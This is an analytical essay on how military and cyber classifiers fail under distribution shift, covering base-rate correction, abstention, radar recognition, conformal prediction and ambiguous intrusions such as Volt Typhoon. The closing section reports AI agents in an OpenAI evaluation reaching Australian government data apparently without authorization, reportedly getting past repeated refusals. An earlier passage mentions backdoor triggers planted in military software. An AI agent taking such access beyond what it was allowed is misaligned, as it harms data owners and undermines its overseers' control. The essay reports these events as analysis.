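In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. A tank under a new type of camouflage net is still a tank, but its image no longer resembles the images of tanks in the training set. Switching to a satellite with a different radar changes every image at once. Cloud or jamming can also remove evidence altogether, and then even a perfect classifier could do no better than move its estimate towards the base rate.

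The base rates of the classes can change while each class looks the same, as when a crisis makes dispersals for war more common. This is usually called prior shift or label shift.

The same activity can also come to mean something different, which statisticians call concept shift. During 1973 Egypt repeatedly moved troops towards the Suez Canal for exercises and then stood them down. In early October it announced another exercise, and Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely until hours before Egyptian forces crossed the canal on 6 October. A classifier trained on the earlier movements would probably have labelled this one an exercise. Sharper images would have helped little, because the troops were doing much the same things as before.

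Engineers can photograph new camouflage and retrain the classifier. They can correct for a new base rate arithmetically if they know what it is. A change in what an adversary's actions mean is far harder to correct for, because engineers may not have a reliable label for the new pattern until an attack occurs.

### Correcting for a new base rate

When one class is rare, developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of both, since a random sample would contain almost none of the rare one. The scores then carry a hidden assumption that half of all cases are real. To remove it, an analyst turns the score into odds and multiplies by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

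corrected odds = reported odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose such a classifier assigns a 90 per cent probability that a launcher is dispersing for war, when only 5 per cent of departures are dispersals.

- Reported odds: 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9
- Prior odds: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053 now, and 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1 in training
- Corrected odds: 9 × 0.053 ≈ 0.47
- Corrected probability: 0.47 ÷ 1.47 ≈ 32%

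The reported odds of 9 mean that a picture like this one is nine times as common among dispersals as among exercises. If dispersals become more or less common, the prior odds change, but this ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, stays the same.

| Real share of departures that are dispersals | What a reported 90% should be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
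| 50% | 90% |

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, also showed how to estimate an unknown base rate from the new cases themselves. Their method starts from the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as a new estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on 500 examples of each class. When one class made up 10 per cent of a new batch of 1,000 cases, the method estimated 14.7 per cent. Using that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent using the true base rate.

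A crisis does not supply such batches of independent cases. If forty launchers leave their garrisons in one night, they are probably all on exercise or all dispersing on a single government order, so they count as one case for estimating a base rate. The method also assumes that each class looks the same as it did in the training data, and *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that such corrections may fail when it does not. The evidence ratio of 9 may also be out of date in a crisis.

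The new base rate therefore has to come from somebody's judgement of the rival, and advisers who disagree about the rival will need different corrections. Software could show a corrected score for each adviser's estimate of the base rate. If a console shows only "90%", users have to correct the score themselves, and they may not know that it needs correcting.

### When to act and when to pass a case on

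Even a correct probability does not settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Acting is a mistake only if the threat is not real, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Waiting is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its average cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

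(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to *p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

The probability threshold for raising an alarm is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent, if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, and about 9 per cent if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The same reasoning produced the 99 per cent threshold for launching on a missile warning.

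The consequences of acting on a false alarm depend on the response, so one alarm can have several thresholds. A corrected probability of 32 per cent easily justifies ordering a second satellite pass, because little is lost if the alarm is false, but bombing the launchers at the same probability would be reckless. A single red light on a console is therefore not enough to guide both decisions.

High thresholds also require more accuracy than they seem to. With a base rate of 5 per cent, a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class must output a probability of about 99.5 per cent before the figure corrected for the base rate reaches 91 per cent. If the classifier is right only 98 per cent of the time when it outputs 99.5 per cent under its training conditions, few tests would detect the error, but the true corrected figure would be 72 per cent.

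A classifier can also abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard method, Chow's rule, for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*, the classifier should answer only when one label's probability exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it abstains when each label's probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

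When false alarms and misses cause unequal losses, the thresholds for acting and standing down move separately. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 10, a miss 1, and a human check 0.5. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to act when the probability of a real threat is above 95 per cent, stand down when it is below 50, and ask a person in between. As the loss from checking rises, the middle band shrinks, and it disappears at about 0.91. An hour's delay matters little when identifying a ship's cargo but is disastrous when a missile is in flight, so referring cases to a person helps least when time is shortest. Its value also depends on what that person does with the case.

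Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Separate thresholds for each class do better when the probabilities are inexact, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested them on remote-sensing images. How much this matters depends on how inexact the probabilities become when the data change.

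### Recognising vehicles by radar

Synthetic aperture radar suits the task of watching mobile launchers because it works at night and through cloud. It builds a picture from radar echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that American defence agencies released in the 1990s. Neural networks now score about 99 per cent on its standard test, but the images show the vehicles in open grass.

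A harder collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), contains drone radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, from bare soil to city streets. *ATRNet-STAR* trained networks on images from some conditions and tested them on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ConvNeXt, a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images.

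| Test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| New radar frequency band | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Radar looking down at a steeper angle | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Vehicles seen from new directions | 21.1 | 26.4 |
| New and more cluttered places | 16.5 | 19.5 |

Accuracy fell modestly with a new sensor and far more at a new location. The smaller training sets in the harder tests could explain part of the drop, but probably not the drop at new locations. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a ConvNeXt network on the same reduced set, and it scored 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training locations but 22.8 per cent on images from new ones.

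To find the cause, Shaya then blacked out a square over the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving the network only the surroundings to learn from. On MSTAR it still identified the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. On the newer collection, when the training and test images came from the same places, it managed 63 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. The networks had learned to use the ground around the vehicles. This misled them in new places, where a network that saw only the vehicle did better (30.8 per cent) than one that saw the whole image. SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did, by four to six points, which their almost identical overall scores did not reveal.

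A classifier trained to recognize launchers in pictures of garrisons and training areas may rely partly on those backgrounds. In a crisis, the launchers move into the forest, where the classifier may be less accurate. Whether any military system has this flaw is not public, but checking for it takes only two extra training runs.

Another of Shaya's experiments shows how gaps in the reference library can affect accuracy. Thirty vehicle types had training images from two radar angles, 45 degrees apart, and the other ten had images from only one. At the angle missing from their training images, the network identified those ten types correctly 9 per cent of the time. When none of the 40 types had training images from that angle, the figure was 22 per cent, so adding images for most types made the missing ones harder to recognise. The network misidentified 89.5 per cent of the ten types' images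 as one of the other thirty. It had apparently learned to classify any vehicle at that angle as one of the types it had been trained on there. It identified the thirty types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so the software would have seemed to a user to be working.

Shaya describes the wrong labels as confident identifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores. Wrong labels are a practical worry whether or not the network is confident. An air force has plenty of images of its own vehicles and few of a rival's newest launcher, so its training data is likely to be thinnest for the object that matters most. Shaya suggests a simple form of abstention that ignores the network's confidence. The operators always know the radar's angle, so the software can compare it with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type and send the case to an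 analyst when the difference is large.

### Objects that are not in the library

That rule cannot help with a weapon that is missing from the library. Most classifiers turn their scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the known labels. A classifier trained on three launchers must divide 100 per cent among those three even when the picture shows a fourth. A high percentage then means only that the picture resembles one launcher much more than the other two.

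Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft variants and tested it on 50 others. They examined the unseen aircraft to which it gave a confidence of 90 per cent or more. The usual rule, which accepts any answer above a confidence threshold, accepted 48 per cent of these as known types. A stronger image-processing network raised the share of known aircraft accepted and named correctly from 10 to 50 per cent, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unseen aircraft accepted as known types to 87 per cent.

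The proposed remedy requires evidence that the picture is close to the training examples of the type the classifier has named. This cut the 87 per cent to 7 per cent. But the new rule also rejected 70 per cent of the aircraft the classifier did know, up from 48 per cent under the old rule. An air-defence centre that used it would have to send most ordinary traffic to a person.

Other detectors of unfamiliar objects work on a similar principle. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes one for drones, which compares a drone's radio signal with the average signal of each known type and labels it unknown if it is too far from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that such distances measure whether an input looks unusual to the network, not whether it is new. If the network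 never learned the feature that separates a new missile from an old one, the new missile will look ordinary. This is a milder form of warhead ambiguity, because the sensor may have recorded the difference even though the software discards it.

### Do confidence scores survive?

Low accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell with it. A classifier that was right 23 per cent of the time and reported 23 per cent confidence would be useless for identification, but it would not mislead anyone about its reliability.

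Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks were often overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by a single constant brought their confidence into line with their accuracy on data like the training data. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections on data that differed from the training data. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the corrections fell short, and ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, did better. Many of these tests used artificially degraded photographs, such as blurred ones. In 2021 Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of datasets with differences between training and test data that occur in practice, such as wildlife cameras in new places and tissue slides from different hospitals.

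*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths, and on two sets of new photographs. The older classifiers grew more overconfident as the damage increased. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same shift towards overconfidence brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. On one set of new photographs, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by two to four points for the newer classifiers and grew by two to five for the older ones.

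Hekler and colleagues also found that recalibrating a network on familiar images could make its confidence scores less accurate on damaged ones. Recalibration cut ConvNeXt's average error in confidence on familiar images from 9.4 points to 1.6. But on severely damaged images, it left EVA, another of the newer networks, with an error about three points larger than without recalibration. The original scores were too cautious for familiar images, and recalibration removed caution that happened to help on damaged ones. An armed force that carefully tunes its software on peacetime data could therefore make it less trustworthy in war.

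Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, two of them from WILDS. Classifiers built on large pretrained models had better-calibrated confidence than those trained from scratch, both on familiar data and after the shift, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, recalibration worked best when a few unrelated images were mixed into the recalibration data. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so a buyer who tests only on familiar data may choose a product that is less well calibrated after a shift. These improvements come from tasks where the labels kept their meaning and there was no opponent.

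The evidence for language models is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the final stage of training, which makes a model helpful in conversation, and less closely afterwards. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a better training method can keep confidence reliable on unfamiliar questions. In its test, a small model trained on easy school science questions answered harder ones and questions from other collections. These results concern the probability a model assigns to one of a few fixed answers, but a chatbot's prose, like the text about the Chinese ship's cargo, comes with no such probability. There is no good evidence that language models express doubt better than image classifiers on data unlike their training data.

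### Sets of labels in place of one

Conformal prediction expresses a classifier's uncertainty by returning a set of labels built to contain the right one in, say, 90 per cent of cases. An engineer takes perhaps 99 labelled cases that the classifier did not train on and gives each an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The 90th smallest score sets the cutoff. If it is 0.7, the set for a new picture includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 30 per cent. A picture rated 55 per cent missile launcher, 35 per cent timber lorry and 10 per cent crane gets the set "launcher or lorry".

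The guarantee rests on a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 in 90 per cent of cases. This holds even for a bad classifier, which merely produces larger sets, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. A crisis breaks this condition. Camouflaged launchers on unfamiliar roads tend to get higher error scores, and the true label is missing from the set more often than the guarantee allows.

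*C-GRPO* (2026) shows that the guarantee falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. At a distance of 0.5, a 90 per cent guarantee can fall to about 40 per cent. This limit gives military planners little reassurance, because nobody can measure the distance to a crisis that has not happened.

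The actual loss varies widely. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examines eight prediction tasks from one company's supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's payment terms or sales office. For each task, Lee trained 50 separate classifiers on records from before February 2020, set the 90 per cent guarantee on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested it on later data. Although the pandemic hit all eight tasks at once, the share of prediction sets that contained the right label fell by 0.1 of a percentage point for sales offices and by 77 points for payment terms. In the tasks that failed badly, the classifiers' predictions became more confident.

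Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but could not predict which would fail. Such tests may therefore show that a crisis has changed the data without showing whether the software still works. A model's reliance on a single piece of information, much like the radar networks' reliance on the ground, was a better predictor of failure. However, this evidence comes from only eight tasks, and two models that relied heavily on one feature avoided the worst failures. Lee also found that this predictor did not work well for neural networks, the kind of model used to classify radar images.

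In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), no method achieved its promised reliability under the most severe shift from its training data unless it could refuse some cases. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovers some of the reliability lost under distribution shift by returning larger sets of possible labels. When the only labels are "exercise" and "attack", the larger set is "exercise or attack", which is the same as no answer. That may still be useful if it stops briefers from presenting a guess as a finding.

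Conformal prediction has a further weakness when the dangerous class is rare, even if the data have not shifted. Its 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all cases. If attack preparations make up 5 per cent of cases, a program that never put "attack" in a set could be right 95 per cent of the time and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can set a separate guarantee for each class, but the calibration data must then include at least nine real attacks for a 90 per cent guarantee on attacks, and at least 99 for a 99 per cent guarantee.

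### Shifts that an opponent causes on purpose

An opponent, unlike the weather, can choose conditions that confuse a classifier. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises a launcher under 99 out of every 100 camouflage patterns. An opponent with a similar classifier could try patterns until one worked, and 300 independent attempts would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The 99 per cent figure is an average across patterns, so it does not measure how well the classifier would perform against a pattern chosen to fool it.

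Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, write that an opponent can corrupt military software by feeding it false sensor data during operations, tampering with its training data, or planting a hidden trigger that makes it malfunction in war after working normally in tests. They say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, and they infer that military systems could suffer them too. Shaya's results suggest that if a network relies on the background, an opponent may be able to change the label simply by parking the vehicle somewhere else.

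Deception can cause escalation even when its purpose is defensive. A state that fears an attack on its missiles may put out decoys so that some real launchers survive. If the decoys work as intended and the rival's software counts them as launchers, it will report a far larger dispersal than actually took place, and the rival may conclude that the other side is preparing to fire.

Discovering tampering is also dangerous. Commanders who learn that an opponent has corrupted one of their systems will not know which of its past reports to believe or which other systems are affected. CSET warns that if war already seemed imminent, these doubts could push leaders to escalate deliberately, because they might prefer to act while their forces still worked.

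### What nobody has tested in public

All of these experiments are stand-ins for real crises, because no armed force has published how its classifiers performed in one. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that military systems are often secret or only partly public, so outsiders must rely on educated guesses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suspect that commercial models now in military use may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. Secret tests may be better than the public ones, but they would still have few genuine examples of the events that matter.

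Data are scarce even for ordinary vehicles. Collecting the *ATRNet-STAR* dataset took eight people six months, and labeling and checking it took sixteen more people about four months. The team hired the vehicles, placed them where it wanted, and flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. Data on a rival's launchers are harder to collect because a military cannot hire the launchers or choose where to place them.

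Simulated images are the obvious substitute for real ones. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) explains that simulators can bounce virtual radar waves off a computer model of a vehicle, but the resulting images do not match real ones perfectly, which causes problems when a classifier trains on them alone. Engineers can at least measure the mismatch for vehicles, because researchers have paired simulated images of ten military vehicles with real ones from the MSTAR dataset, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes.

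A classifier cannot be trained on real examples of a nuclear missile attack, so it learns what its designers imagine one would look like. If they share Petrov's belief that a real attack would be a massive salvo, their software will give a low score to five missiles from one base. Petrov could explain his belief to his superiors, and they could argue with it. A commander using the classifier sees a low score, with nothing to show that it depends on the designers' opinion about how the enemy thinks.

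## Cyber intrusions that could be spying or preparation for attack

When a power company finds a foreign intruder in its computers, investigators can often work out which machines the intruder entered and when. The government will also want to know why, but collecting information and preparing to cut off the electricity in a war can look the same until the power goes out. A DF-26 missile on the road already carries either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, whereas the government behind an intrusion may not yet have decided what to do with the access.

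### One way in, two uses

Serious cyberattacks usually need long preparation inside the target's network. Armed forces call this operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham 2020) explains that attackers have to learn how a particular system works before they can do it much damage. The Stuxnet attack, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, followed months and perhaps years of reconnaissance. Hackers spent a long time inside Ukraine's electricity networks before they caused blackouts in 2015 and 2016. Attacks that skip this stage, like Iran's attacks on American banks in 2012, tend to be weak.

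Spying on a network takes much of the same work as preparing to attack it. Intruders can use access gained for espionage to carry out sabotage, without any earlier sign of the change that defenders could detect. There is some evidence that the intrusion behind the first Ukrainian blackout began as spying and only later became an attack, so any label for its early weeks would have been doubtful. Labeling that activity "attack" in hindsight would train a classifier to treat ordinary spying as sabotage, while labeling it "spying" would train the classifier to miss the early stages of a similar attack.

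An intrusion that began at the start of a crisis, or that the intruder made little effort to hide, may be meant for immediate use. A water plant's control systems contain less to steal than a ministry's email, so sabotage is the more likely purpose of an intrusion there. None of these signs is decisive, because routine intelligence collection can produce all of them.

Suppose that a rival has gained lasting access to a power grid's network and that analysts put the chance of its attacking the grid this year at 5 per cent. If the rival's leaders have not yet decided whether to attack, the traces in the network are the same whatever they eventually choose. The evidence ratio is therefore 1, and even a flawless classifier would leave the estimate at 5 per cent. Analysts could use the classifier to learn a great deal about what the intruder can do, but their estimate of the chance of attack has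 to come from their view of the rival.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan, a specialist in cyber conflict, applied Jervis's security dilemma to this problem in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017).

1. A state that might want to attack a rival's networks in a war has to break in during peacetime, because it will not have time once the war starts.
2. A state that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break in, since spying on a rival's hackers is a good way to learn what they are planning.
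3. The rival finds the intruder and cannot tell an attacker from a nervous defender. The cautious assumption is that it has found an attacker.
4. The rival strengthens its defences and breaks into more of the first state's networks, partly to find out what is going on.
5. The first state finds these new intruders and has the same difficulty in interpreting them.

States can ease the ordinary security dilemma by buying plainly defensive weapons, but hardly any cyber intrusion is plainly defensive. Reassuring the target does not work well either. Admitting to an intrusion helps the target shut the intruder out, and a promise to use the access only for spying is hard to trust because the intruder could quickly use the same access to attack.

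American reactions to past intrusions fit the third and fourth steps. In 1998 and 1999 Russian hackers copied material from unclassified American networks. Richard Clarke, a senior White House official, called it "cyberwar reconnaissance", and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress in a secret briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The American government broke into Russian computers to learn more. In 2015, after another Russian intrusion, the defence secretary, Ash Carter, expressed the general attitude when he said that it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks". The United States did not respond to either episode with armed force, so the dilemma explains American suspicion better than it predicts war.

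### A crisis between the United States and China

Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, who studies Chinese strategy, asked whether the cybersecurity dilemma could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a conflict. The two countries had not had a military crisis since they developed cyber weapons in the mid-2000s, so Buchanan and Cunningham examined official statements, Chinese military writing, and how each government authorises its hackers.

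A crisis might start with a collision between two military aircraft. While leaders on both sides decide whether to back down, network defenders search harder than usual, and one side finds an intruder in an important command network. The intruder has probably been there for months or years, but leaders learn of it only during the crisis. The harder search can also mislead software that counts intrusions. If a rival has kept several hundred footholds for years and defenders normally find one a week, searching twenty times as hard will turn up about twenty a week, although the rival has done nothing new. Checking when each intruder first got in would reveal the mistake if the records go back far enough.

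Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways leaders might respond to an intrusion. They might use force because the intrusion frightens them, which would be inadvertent escalation, or because they wanted to escalate anyway. They might dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously but hold back because a war would do too much damage.

Several pressures push leaders towards treating an intrusion as preparation for attack. Expelling an intruder and cleaning a network takes time, and an attack could follow quickly, so leaders may want to use their forces before an attack disables them. The crisis also makes a hostile interpretation seem natural. Research by the political scientist Rose McDermott suggests that anger makes people readier to take risks and retaliate, while fear makes them more cautious. Specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present when leaders discuss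 the intrusion.

The evidence from the American and Chinese governments is mixed. American policy recognised that a rival might mistake spying for preparation to attack, and the Obama administration kept tight control over operations that might escalate. The first Trump administration loosened that control. Chinese writings acknowledged that the two activities are hard to tell apart but did not discuss the consequences of confusing them, perhaps because China had not considered the danger or thought it small. The two governments had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber operations. Buchanan and Cunningham accept that their evidence could support the view that there is no special risk, and conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed", which seems about as much as documents can establish.

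### Inside nuclear command networks

Intrusions matter most in the networks that control nuclear weapons. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a government could wrongly believe that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake spying for sabotage. Malware aimed at a conventional system could accidentally spread into a nuclear one, especially where the two are entangled. Or the government could blame its opponent in the crisis for someone else's intrusion.

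Spying on these networks can be entirely defensive. Each side in a crisis wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and a source inside the command network could watch continuously, which satellites in low orbit cannot do. But the target may be alarmed even if it correctly concludes that the intruder is a spy, because the stolen information could include the positions of mobile missiles. The target also knows for certain that a defence has failed, whereas a state that camouflages its launchers generally never learns whether the camouflage worked unless somebody attacks them.

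A false alarm about a cyberattack can also last indefinitely, whereas a false report of incoming missiles lasts only until they should have landed. Acton adds that a government that doubts its ability to detect a sophisticated cyberattack could reasonably suspect one without any evidence. Suppose leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has sabotaged their command network, and that their software would catch one such attack in ten. If the software finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 18 per cent. A radar that detects no missiles is far more reassuring, because it would rarely miss a real attack. Acton also expects operators to be tempted to blame hackers for an ordinary breakdown, especially if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible.

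Working out what a piece of malware does can take longer than a fast-moving crisis allows. Even if analysts quickly and correctly found that it could only spy, the intruder could return through the same security gap with more harmful malware until engineers found and closed the gap.

The most likely danger depends on which country is the target. China and Russia already fear being disarmed, so American spying could add to the pressure they feel in a crisis to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. The United States has more confidence in its forces and is more likely to misread an intrusion as preparation for a nuclear attack. In 2020, American policy explicitly kept open a nuclear response to attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems.

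Governments may avoid these networks for that reason. The researcher Dakota Cary argued on Lawfare that touching nuclear command and control is an "absolute red line" for any state with serious hackers. Cary inferred this from Cold War habits, without access to secret intelligence. If the norm holds, intrusions should be rarer, but defenders would be more alarmed by each one they found because they would no longer regard it as routine spying.

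### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of analysts assigning a purpose to an intrusion is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers active in American infrastructure since at least 2021. According to Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, CISA (the American civilian agency for network security), the National Security Agency and the FBI went further. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, they judged with "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical systems.

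The agencies gave several kinds of evidence. The victims were mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, including some in Guam, and many had little that a spy would want. The intruders explored the networks and stole login details but took no other data, according to security companies whose findings matched the agencies' own. They went back to the same organisations for years to maintain their access, and had kept footholds in some for at least five years. In one case they had reached a control system and were in a position to reach another.

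Together these clues make ordinary espionage a poor explanation, since a spy would be unlikely to go five years without stealing anything. The agencies were confident that China was building a capability to use "in the event of" a major crisis or conflict, but they gave no view on how likely a crisis or conflict was. An official who hears "high confidence" and "destructive" in the same briefing could easily mistake the judgement for a forecast of an attack.

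In 2018 the United States accused Russia of penetrating its energy, nuclear, water and other sectors. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) found no sign that Russia had ever used this access to cause disruption, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, when many people expected it to. An analyst who labelled those intrusions "preparation for attack" in 2018 may have been right that Russia was preparing, but would have been wrong to expect an attack.

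Lonergan and Poznansky also criticise American policymakers for lumping Volt Typhoon together with Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese operation that broke into telephone companies to spy on Americans, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. They recommend responding to Salt Typhoon with counterintelligence and better defences, and to Volt Typhoon mainly by deterring a war with China. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on each operation keeping its current purpose, and hackers who can listen to a telephone network might also be able to disrupt it.

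Even specialists' records label intrusions inconsistently. Bamber and Shelley's case study, published by the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), describes Volt Typhoon as a "long-running espionage campaign" that analysts assessed to be preparation for disruption, and classifies it partly as data theft. CISA's evidence of preparation was partly that the group took almost no data. A developer who trained a classifier on public databases would inherit such contradictions and have little chance of resolving them.

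An admission from China would help resolve the ambiguity, and the United States may have received one. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Chinese officials discussed the intrusions with American officials at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's account, in which the Chinese side linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. That link would be consistent with a deliberate threat. The Americans may therefore have been reading a signal that Beijing meant to send, in which case the classification was correct and any escalation was intended.

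The group is still active. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported in October that the group had infiltrated hundreds of infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said Energy Department facilities were among the places affected.

### What software can do so far

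Software does three different jobs for network defenders, and it is much better at some than at others.

Detecting intrusions is the most automated step. Programs have scanned networks for malicious files and odd behaviour for decades, because there is too much traffic for people to read. They still miss a lot, including the footholds that Volt Typhoon held for five years. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that defensive AI has historically had trouble keeping up with attackers, and thinks it is unclear which side better AI will help, since an AI intruder may also become better at behaving like a genuine user. In practice, detection programs often end by alerting a person. After its own agents got into outside networks in 2026, OpenAI said that its new monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

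Identifying the intruder is partly automated. AI can search far more data for links between attacks, and Lohn expects this could cut months from the process. But AI also removes clues. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same model to write their code, it becomes harder to tell them apart by that code, and a state could tell a model to imitate another country's hackers. Some evidence would remain, such as who owns the machines behind the attack and what foreign leaders say in private. Attribution is also a political decision, which software does not speed up. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* found that governments made no joint attributions that year for incidents targeting the European Union.

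People still make most judgements about an intruder's purpose. Investigators who had worked inside the victims' networks made the Volt Typhoon assessment. A language model could now draft a similar one in minutes, much as a chatbot supplied the story about the Chinese ship's cargo, but it would have no more evidence about Beijing's plans than the investigators did.

Lohn suggests that AI might change the problem in two ways. First, if it shortens an attack from months to hours, states will have less need to break into each other's networks in advance, so an intruder found in peacetime is more likely to be a spy. But spies could also switch to sabotage faster. Second, defenders might capture an AI agent and question it, or run it in a sealed test environment, to see whether it would do damage. Investigators cannot do this with a foreign hacker. A harmless result would be reassuring only if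 the agent's owners could not replace or update it, and Lohn advises assuming that they could.

### Agents that no state had sent

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health system. OpenAI found out in mid-August and emailed a general government address on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September, calling it "unauthorized access" to "non-public files" by an agent that had found a way past repeated refusals. His government set up a task force and considered a referral to the police.

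Researchers soon questioned whether it was a hack. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the site and found that its code sent visitors to a section that needed no login, so the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Ciaran Martin (not the reporter), a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether the episode was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity records, which might have settled the question.

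The agent had no political purpose. According to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), OpenAI's models were looking up answers to questions about Australia in an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI apologised on 29 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had at that point counted three breaches of Australian bodies and judged activity at a fourth, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to be "consistent with public access". The research lab Transluce, working from public records, had concluded that the same group of agents used genuine attack methods against the institute in May and June. OpenAI and Transluce may have been describing different visits, but if not, they gave opposite labels to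 the same behaviour.

In this case, the questions about detection, identity and purpose all had unusual answers. Whether there was an intrusion depended on what the site's owners had meant to allow. The software responsible belonged to a company, which identified it after reviewing its own records. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, differed slightly because the victim made it public in July, five days before OpenAI confirmed it. The purpose was neither spying nor preparation for attack, so a classifier with only those two labels would have been wrong whichever it chose.

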